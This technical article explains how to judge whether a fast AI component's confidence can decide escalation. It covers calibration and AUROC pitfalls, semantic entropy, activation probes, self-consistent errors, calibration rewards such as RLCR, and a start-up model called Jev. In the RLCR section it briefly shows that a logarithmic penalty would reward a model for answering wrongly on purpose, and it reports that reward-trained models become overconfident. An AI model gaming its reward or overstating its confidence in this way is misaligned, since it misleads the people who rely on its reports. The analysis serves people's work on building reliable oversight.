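The table's last row assumes a slow component that is right on 90 percent of the tickets it receives. B's gate escalates the 250 low-confidence tickets, so the system gets 735 + 225 = 960 right. A's gate can only pick 250 at random, so its system gets 600 + 225 = 825 right. The assumption favors B, since tickets that are hard for the fast component are often hard for the slow one too. But B's system would still get more tickets right than A's as long as the slow component was right on more than 36 percent of the tickets B escalates.

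In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it doesn't show whether confidence matches accuracy. For a gate with a fixed budget of escalations, the example suggests that AUROC is more useful. But calibration becomes important when a company sets the threshold by cost, escalating when p is below q − c/L. If an error costs 20 cents and slow reasoning costs 5, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. B's reported confidence on its hard tickets is 0.70, so the gate escalates none of them. Its real accuracy on them is 0.26, so each escalation would have cost 5 cents and saved an expected 12.8 cents in errors.

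The company can correct this without retraining B by replacing each reported confidence with the accuracy it measured on old tickets, so that 0.95 becomes 0.98 and 0.70 becomes 0.26. The AUROC stays at 0.92. No such adjustment would help A, because it gives every ticket the same score. So poor discrimination is usually the more serious defect in a fast component.

### How the measures mislead

The calibration error depends on how the tester draws the bins. If all of B's tickets went into one wide bin, the average confidence would be 0.89 against an accuracy of 0.80, and the ECE would drop from 0.13 to 0.09, because B's slight underconfidence on easy tickets would cancel part of its overconfidence on hard ones. Very narrow bins raise the error, since a bin with only a few cases will show a gap by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo,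 Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width, while *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put an equal number of cases in each of 15 bins, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. The 2017 paper also defines a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.44 for B.

AUROC can be high simply because some groups of cases are harder than others. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a small example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. A formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates the two effects:

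pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In Zhou's example λ is 0.18, so comparisons between the questions make up most of the result.

The effect is just as large in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested predictors of AI agent failure. A predictor that used only the difficulty of the task had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled across tasks, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used the agent's steps had pooled scores of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), assigning every task the average difficulty of its benchmark was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.806.

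Whether this is a fault depends on the gate's job. A support desk wants to find the harder tickets, so it helps if confidence is low on security tickets and high on password resets. But a rule that escalates every security ticket would help as much, and the confidence score may be useless for finding the one password reset that went wrong. The pooled figure also changes when the mix of tickets changes, even if the model performs the same on each type.

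A change in the mix of cases can reverse a comparison between two confidence scores. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 scores on 11,019 answers from one language model across four tasks. In 66 of the 595 possible pairs, one score had the higher AUROC on every task separately but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. No such reversal occurred in a test with corrupted photographs, where all 15 comparisons that had the same winner in each of four families of corruption kept that winner in every mixture. A company that chooses between two classifiers should look at the AUROC for each type of ticket as well as the total.

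None of these measures accounts for the cost of an error. Suppose B's 15 errors at high confidence each cost $2, or 4 cents per ticket kept. If one of them is a data leak that costs $500, the figure rises to 70 cents, but the accuracy, ECE and AUROC don't change. Similarly, in *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark for medical diagnosis, the older model GPT-4o had an AUROC of about 0.83 but identified only 52 percent of ill patients at the default threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold to balance the two kinds of error raised that to 65 percent. When confident errors are the main worry, Roitman prefers log loss, which is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log loss, whereas no single error can add more than 1 to the Brier total.

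The labels may also be wrong. If 10 of B's 15 confident errors were really tickets that staff had filed in the wrong queue, its true risk at 75 percent coverage would be 0.7 percent instead of 2 percent. Wrong labels distort the figures most where the model makes few errors, which is where a company decides whether it can leave the fast component unsupervised. Hao and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ImageNet and in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, by flagging cases where two models both disagreed with the label at high confidence. Someone still has to check the flagged cases by hand, since both models may make the same mistake. Wrong labels that the classifier has learned to reproduce are harder to find, because the test counts its answers as correct.

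### The same question in other words

A tester can measure stability by wording each case in several ways and recording how often the answer changes and how much the confidence shifts. High stability isn't evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that sends every ticket to billing is perfectly stable. But low stability means that part of the measured performance depends on how the test cases were worded.

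The list of options matters as much as the wording. The ticket with softmax scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 had a probability of 0.76 for billing. If the company adds a refunds queue and the ticket scores 2.5 for it, the probability of billing falls to 0.52, and the system escalates an answer that used to pass a threshold of 0.70. The ratio between billing and account access stays the same. But Roitman cites work on decision models in which an irrelevant extra option also shifted the relative scores of the others, by 3 to 12 percent. Roitman blames the softmax formula, but softmax preserves those ratios as long as the underlying scores don't change, so the extra option must also affect how the model scores the rest.

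Adding a "none of these" option may not help a classifier handle tickets that fit no queue. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. The size of the effect may be different in newer models, but a company can easily run the same test on its own classifier.

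### From image classifiers to language models

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues later found that this had changed as networks grew. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, an old five-layer network had an ECE of about 5 percent, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the network's probabilities got worse late in training even as its error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent.

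They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the probability of billing for the original four-queue ticket drops from 0.76 to 0.53. The order of the queues doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting T on held-out images reduced the large network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

Language models changed in the opposite direction, from poor calibration to good. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering and concluded with "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters, and that calibration improved with size. These were base models, which have only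 learned to predict text. Versions trained into assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, but the researchers warned that heavier training might damage calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to questions with free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The proposed explanation is partly proved and partly conjecture. If a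 base model had 70 percent confidence in answers that were right 60 percent of the time, slightly lowering that confidence would reduce its training loss, so ordinary training should remove the discrepancy. This explanation applies only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced.

Later experiments support the view that the training objective is the cause. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for one small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven tasks. The model was well calibrated after learning to imitate correct answers but overconfident after optimising a reward, and a further round of imitation could reduce the overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tried a range of rewards on three small models, and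 the one given only for correct answers led to the most overconfidence. Such a reward does nothing to encourage low confidence in wrong answers. Training on human feedback can add another bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the reward models used in this training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

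Developers publish little about the effect on their own products. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers often can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities, so they ask it to state its confidence as a number. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that in the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stated confidence was higher than accuracy for every model.

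*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and reporting 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Within each generation the larger model scored better, and GPT-5 scored better at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141). Small models and low-effort settings are the natural choices for a fast component, so a company that picks one for its speed may also get less reliable confidence estimates.

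The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and discrimination. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5 percent right, against 82.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and still had a Brier score of 0.105. Someone with the same accuracy who reported 70.5 percent confidence on every question would have scored 0.208, so most of the volunteer's good result came from separating likely answers from guesses. That was easier than usual because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

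Stated confidence is least useful in small open models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROC values between 0.53 and 0.68, which suggest some discrimination, but these came from the 3 to 13 percent of responses in which a model reported less than its maximum confidence. If 97 percent of cases have the same score, a gate can escalate either the other 3 percent or everything. The models' average confidence tracked question difficulty, so they had some usable information about difficulty, but asking for a number mostly failed to elicit it.

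## Which signals show that a fast answer may be wrong?

Besides asking the model how sure it is, a gate can use the probabilities the model computed while answering, compare several answers to the same question, examine the model's internal activations, or test the answer itself. Some of these signals need almost no extra computation, while others need many times as much as the answer did. Each misses certain errors, and the most troublesome are wrong answers that the model gives confidently every time.

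### Token probabilities and margins

With a classifier, the gate can use the highest probability or its margin over the second-highest. The margin is 0.59 for the billing ticket (0.76 against 0.17), but only 0.04 for the locked-out customer's ticket (0.45 against 0.41).

A language model produces a probability for each token, so the gate has to combine them. Multiplying them penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12. The gate can average the logarithms instead:

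s = −(1/T) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(T)]

T is the number of tokens, p(t) is the probability of token t given the ones before it, and a higher s means lower confidence. If only a few tokens matter, such as the answer letters in a multiple-choice question, Hao and colleagues use only those tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. They calibrated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on half of a set of MMLU questions, and its calibration error on the other half fell from 0.18 to 0.09. A correction fitted to old cases can therefore work on new ones of the same kind.

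Averaging over tokens can hide a doubtful digit, because most tokens in a worked solution are predictable and one digit hardly changes the average. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) found that the average score did worse than chance at detecting errors in long chains of sums, with an AUROC of 0.43. They suspect that harder sums led to longer solutions with more predictable filler, but they didn't test this. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the same score reached 0.65.

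### Repeated samples

A low token probability may only mean that the model could word the same answer in several ways. Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning instead. The model answers the question k times with some randomness, and a second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. The gate then computes

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Dividing by ln k puts the result on a scale from 0, when all the answers agree, to 1, when they all differ. Ten answers in groups of six, three and one have an H of 0.90, or 0.39 on that scale. This is the simple version that Pishehvar and colleagues used. The original also weights the answers by their probability.

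The grouping can easily go wrong. In one test, several answers correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details. A short answer doesn't imply those details, so the answers went into separate groups and the entropy was close to its maximum. Pishehvar and colleagues solved this by extracting the final answers before comparing them.

The method requires generating k complete answers, and it suits only components whose answers can vary for the same input. The support desk's classifier returns the same scores every time. Drawing labels at random from those scores would only give a noisy estimate of probabilities that the gate already has.

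### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They drew 15 random samples in addition to each model's standard answer, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. They then tested several signals on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, were:

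| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors, but it was little better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. The pattern was similar in the other three models. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A gate that relies on sampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that better models make. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's leading models.

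Misleading associations in the training data are one reason these signals can miss wrong answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly a person's surname predicted facts such as their birthplace. As the association grew stronger, detectors based on token probabilities, attention and activations all got worse at finding false answers. The team then asked GPT-5 and three other models the factual questions in SimpleQA, and used Wikipedia to measure how often the subjects of each question and answer appeared together. When the subjects appeared together more often, the models stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently, even when the answers were wrong.

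The support desk's thank-you note is the same kind of case, and running the classifier on it again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Asking the model or a second model

Asking a model for its confidence takes only a few extra tokens, but the number is often uninformative. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested language models that describe another model's activations in words. The models' stated confidence was not a useful signal, but agreement over 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on one benchmark, but both were close to chance on another.

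A better method is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True". This gives a finer scale than a number the model writes out. On self-consistent errors, it beat token probability in six of Tan's eight comparisons. But the same network produces both the answer and the check, so the association that led to a wrong answer may also raise the probability of "True".

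A different model is less likely to make the same mistake. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that wrong answer to only 9.6 percent. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore expose most of these errors. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. Disagreement could still signal an error in these cases, since two models can both be wrong but give different answers.

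Disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right, and running a second model of the same size roughly doubles the compute. The second model may also share the first's misleading associations, since models train on much of the same text. Pishehvar and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement among small models was less useful on short factual questions without reference material, where token probability did better.

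### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and called the difference between the two averages w. A new question's score is

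score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where h is its list of activations and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The probe worked well with only 160 labelled questions. It used the activations at the end of the question, before any answer existed, so a router could use it too. The calculation takes very little time compared with writing an answer, but the company needs access to the activations, which outside providers of commercial models may not offer.

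Recent comparisons mostly favour probes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a linear probe detected invented details in long answers with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.89 for two Llama models, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 for semantic entropy. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 types of input to a probe across five models and seven datasets. Activations averaged over tokens and layers gave an AUROC of 0.83, while token entropy alone gave 0.58. The advantage was less certain in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tried to predict when misleading shortcuts would affect a model's answers to physics problems. The probe scored 0.76 and an entropy measure scored 0.73, a difference well within the margin of error.

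A probe can also replace repeated sampling. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Kossen and colleagues, who trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single forward pass. This avoids most of the computation, but these probes will probably miss self-consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

Ashuach and colleagues used probes to predict one model's errors from another model's activations on the same question. This worked about as well as using the model's own activations, so much of what the probes detect must be the difficulty of the question. The model's own activations had a small advantage, of about 5 percent, only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and they had none in maths. A company that uses a closed model could therefore train a probe on an open model's activations instead. But a probe that mainly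 measures difficulty will also send the slow component questions that are too hard for it.

### How well do probes carry over?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA and then tested them on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a predictor that used only a numerical representation of the question's text, and they also asked the models for their confidence. The average AUROCs across six models were:

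| Test questions | Probe | Text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-only predictor did best on the familiar questions and lost most of its advantage elsewhere. The probe carried over well to most of the factual questions and to simple sums, but was barely better than chance on word problems. One exception to the averages was Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple sums, higher than its probe's 0.84.

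Training the probe on maths helps. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) reached an average AUROC of 0.84 this way for a small maths model, again using activations from before the answer. But when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the model's success rate rose from 87 to 92 percent and the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76. The linear probe's AUROC probably fell partly because the result now depended more on reasoning the model hadn't yet written. A router should therefore be able to predict a quick answer's success more accurately than a slow one's.

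How well a signal works also depends on the type of error. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums identified errors in single steps of GSM8K solutions with up to 85 percent accuracy. Checking one calculation after the model has done it is much easier than predicting from the question whether a whole solution will work. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), signals from how the model's reasoning developed carried over between categories of maths problem, but not between datasets.

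Probes can also learn shortcuts, such as a link between long answers and wrong ones. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word was accurate. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so answer length did not help predict the label. With a small Gemma model, this probe scored slightly lower than an ordinary one on TriviaQA (0.76 against 0.77) but higher on two unfamiliar sets of questions, HaluEval (0.74 against 0.65) and PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects (0.65 against 0.54). However, the two probes used activations from different positions in the text, so the new labels may not explain the whole improvement.

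Results conflict on how complex a probe should be. Bhandari's small neural networks beat linear probes in five of six tests on unfamiliar data, but more complex probes generally did worse in Srey's study. This may be because Bhandari's team had far more training data, with over 600,000 examples for each model compared with about 800 for each dataset in Srey's study. Srey's team also found that raw activations worked best on familiar questions, while compact summaries of token probabilities or of the variation between layers held up better on new tasks. When the team tested its probes on claims in long texts about people, films and landmarks, some probes performed close to chance on some topics.

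A support desk that adds a new product should therefore retest its probe on new tickets. Retraining may not need many labelled examples, since Srey's probes reached most of their accuracy with 128 to 256.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector measures how different a case is from earlier examples. One method that Srey and colleagues tested takes the activations from correct answers, computes their average μ and their covariance Σ (how they vary together), and measures the distance of a new activation h from that average:

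D = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

These distances give more weight to differences in directions where the earlier examples varied little. Probes that used only these distances had an average AUROC of 0.65. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), two label-free novelty scores had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57 on three models, while the best probes trained on labelled errors reached 0.76 to 0.89.

Novelty detectors are mainly useful for warning that new cases no longer resemble those used to calibrate the other signals. Novelty is a poor guide to error on ordinary test questions, because a model can get a familiar question wrong and an unusual one right, but those tests show little about how well a detector gives this warning. Pishehvar and colleagues saw an example while building a system to look up similar past questions. They twice compared numerical representations from two different models by accident,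 and noticed the mistake because the similarity to the nearest stored questions fell to between 0.01 and 0.03. A novelty detector would probably miss the thank-you note, though, because most of the note's wording is ordinary.

### Checkers

A checker tests the answer itself, for example by running a program or simulating a robot's path. It can catch a self-consistent error because its result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. At the support desk, a program could check that every invoice visible on a customer's page belongs to that customer. That would catch the data leak even with the classifier's confidence at 0.97.

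A checker can only catch what it tests for, and it may contain a bug. Pishehvar and colleagues first graded PopQA answers by looking for the correct name in the last sentence of each reply, so they marked many correct answers wrong. When they searched the whole reply, the larger model's measured accuracy rose from 12 to 28 percent. A language-model judge is also much less reliable than an exact test. In *Confidence Without Cause*, a judge given no examples scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

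### What the signal should predict

Because the slow component can also be wrong, Pishehvar and colleagues separate three things a signal could predict: whether the small model is wrong, whether escalating would fix the answer, and whether the large model is right. They tested 250 GSM8K problems with two Gemma 3 models, of 1 and 12 billion parameters, and drew ten samples from the small one for each problem. The AUROCs were:

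| Target | Semantic entropy | Token probability | Problem difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.647 | 0.649 |
| Escalating would fix it | 0.734 | 0.648 | 0.522 |
| Large model is right | 0.639 | 0.490 | 0.633 |

The small model got 62.8 percent of the problems wrong. The large model could fix 20 percent of the total, and both models were wrong on the other 42.8 percent. The small model's answers vary in both cases, so semantic entropy can't easily distinguish the errors the large model could fix from those it couldn't. Pishehvar and colleagues also trained a probe on a smaller arithmetic test to predict whether passing a problem to the large model would help. The probe raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.90, but the final test had only 26 questions.

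The last column of the table is a control for question difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend comparing every signal with difficulty to see whether the signal adds anything. For GSM8K, they measured difficulty by counting the calculation lines in the official solution, which a real gate wouldn't have. Semantic entropy still detected the small model's errors much better than this count did, and a second sample of 150 problems gave nearly the same result (0.863).

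On synthetic chains of sums, a simple control rule predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. In two runs on the same 96 questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867, while a rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations had 0.839 and 0.830. The gate could have made equally good decisions from the question alone, without running a model. The two runs also showed that random variation in the samples could change the AUROC by about 0.04, so smaller differences mean little.

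Another check is to compare a perfect gate with always using the large model. A gate can improve on the large model's accuracy only where the small model is right and the large one is wrong. Such questions allowed a gain of at most 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K, and only 2.1 on the synthetic sums. A small trial on PopQA found none, and both models were wrong on 72 percent of the trial's questions. Looking up the facts would be more useful there than escalating. This check covers only accuracy, so a gate that just matches the large model may still be worthwhile if it saves enough compute.

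The GSM8K result may somewhat overstate how well semantic entropy detects errors. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens and took the last number in it as the answer. If the limit cut off some solutions, that number would often be an intermediate value that was wrong and differed between samples, which makes errors easier to detect. The result also comes from a single pair of models.

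### The cost of sampling

Sampling can cost more than the escalations it avoids. Let an answer from the small model cost 1 unit and an answer from the large model cost γ. With k samples per question and an escalation rate r, the average cost is k + rγ. This is less than the cost of always using the large model only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

If the gate draws ten samples from the small model and escalates 30 percent of questions, it saves compute only when the large model uses more than 14.3 times as much compute per answer as the small one. In the GSM8K experiment, the large model used about 12 times as much, estimated from parameter counts. Accuracy was highest when the gate escalated 56 percent of questions. At that rate, it used 16.7 units of compute per question, where one unit is a single small-model answer, compared with 12 for always using the large model.

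Using fewer samples solved much of this problem. In a separate set of runs, the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.862 with ten samples, 0.865 with five and 0.791 with three. With five samples and an escalation rate of 55 percent, usage fell to 11.6 units, slightly less than when always using the large model, and accuracy was higher.

Pishehvar and colleagues also stored the results for 150 past problems and predicted each new result from the most similar ones. This used only 6.8 units per question at the same 56 percent escalation rate, but it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.607. On the synthetic sums, it predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. The researchers suspected that it was only matching questions of equal difficulty, because a question's difficulty correlated almost perfectly with that of its neighbours (0.98). They therefore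 expected the method to fail on GSM8K, where difficulty is much harder to judge from the wording, and the AUROC fell to 0.518. Building the store used 3,300 units, so the method would need about 635 questions before it used fewer units overall than always using the large model.

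## Can a fast model be trained to know its own uncertainty?

Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training, or train the model to report probabilities that match how often it is right. Both approaches can greatly improve calibration on cases like those in the training data. They improve discrimination less, so a model whose probabilities are accurate on average may still be little help to a gate that must find individual errors.

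### Correcting probabilities after training

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which needs only one number, the divisor T. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes how to choose T. An engineer collects labelled cases and finds the T that gives the lowest average log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Confident mistakes add the most to that loss, so a model that often makes them gets a T above 1, which moves its probabilities closer together.

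The method fits only one number, T, so it needs few labels but can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Classifier B, from the earlier example, was slightly underconfident on easy tickets and very overconfident on hard ones. A T above 1 lowers its confidence on both, and a T below 1 raises it on both, so no single T can correct both errors.

Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible methods. Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy measured in its range, which is how the company corrected B. Isotonic regression is similar, but it fits the ranges to the data and never maps a higher original score to a lower corrected one. The single temperature was still often the most effective method. All three assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

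With two options, temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so a gate that escalates the least confident 20 percent would pick the same cases as before. With more options, the order can change somewhat, but the method isn't designed to improve it.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Training a model to report its confidence requires a score that it can't improve by exaggerating. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of s. The expected penalty is

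p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on s, and the first is zero only when s = p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so training would push it towards false certainty.

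Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and developers already use it to train most classifiers. Those classifiers can still be overconfident on new cases, because training rewards accurate probabilities only on the training examples.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

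R = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the model's stated confidence. At s = 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, even though this avoids the penalty. When the model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, 0.36 for one with a 60 percent chance, and zero for one that is certain to be wrong.

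The proof works for the Brier score and other bounded penalties but not for the logarithmic penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, which is worse than the zero the model would get for an answer it knows is wrong. When its chance of being right is below about 65 percent, the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem, because its training scores the probability it gives to the correct option, and it can't choose an easier answer to be graded on.

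The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other data ECE | Other data AUROC |
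|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary training on HotpotQA (62.1 percent against 63.0). It also beat a second model of the same size trained only to judge the first one's answers. But the token probabilities from ordinary training had a slightly better AUROC on HotpotQA, despite being badly calibrated, so a gate with a fixed number of escalations would have done at least as well using them.

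The results on other datasets are stronger for discrimination (an AUROC of 0.68) than for calibration (an ECE of 0.21). The model also wrote out its reasoning and an analysis of its uncertainty before it gave a probability. RLCR therefore shows that a calibration reward works for a slow component, but a fast one has to produce its probability without that writing.

### Jev and its claims

In September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model built to estimate its own uncertainty in one pass. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), he argues that a model that does a task correctly 95 percent of the time can't automate it unless it also flags the other 5 percent.

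Jev answers typed questions rather than writing text. A program sends it one or more questions along with a "state", such as a support ticket and the customer's record. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. Jev answers a Choice question with one option from a list, a Score question with a position on a described scale, and a "Noul" question (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution) with the probability that a statement is true. It answers all the questions in parallel and independently. The company recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and suggests splitting harder ones into simpler questions and combining the answers in code.

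For Choice questions, Jev returns a probability for each option and a separate confidence figure. With K options and a highest probability of p, the confidence is (Kp − 1)/(K − 1). The ticket with a 0.76 probability for billing among four queues would have a confidence of 0.68, so it would pass a threshold of 0.70 on probability but fail it on confidence.

Almeida claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, costs $0.042 per million input tokens, gives calibrated probabilities, and is about as intelligent as existing language models on suitable questions. He also writes that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list. It can still choose the wrong option with high confidence.

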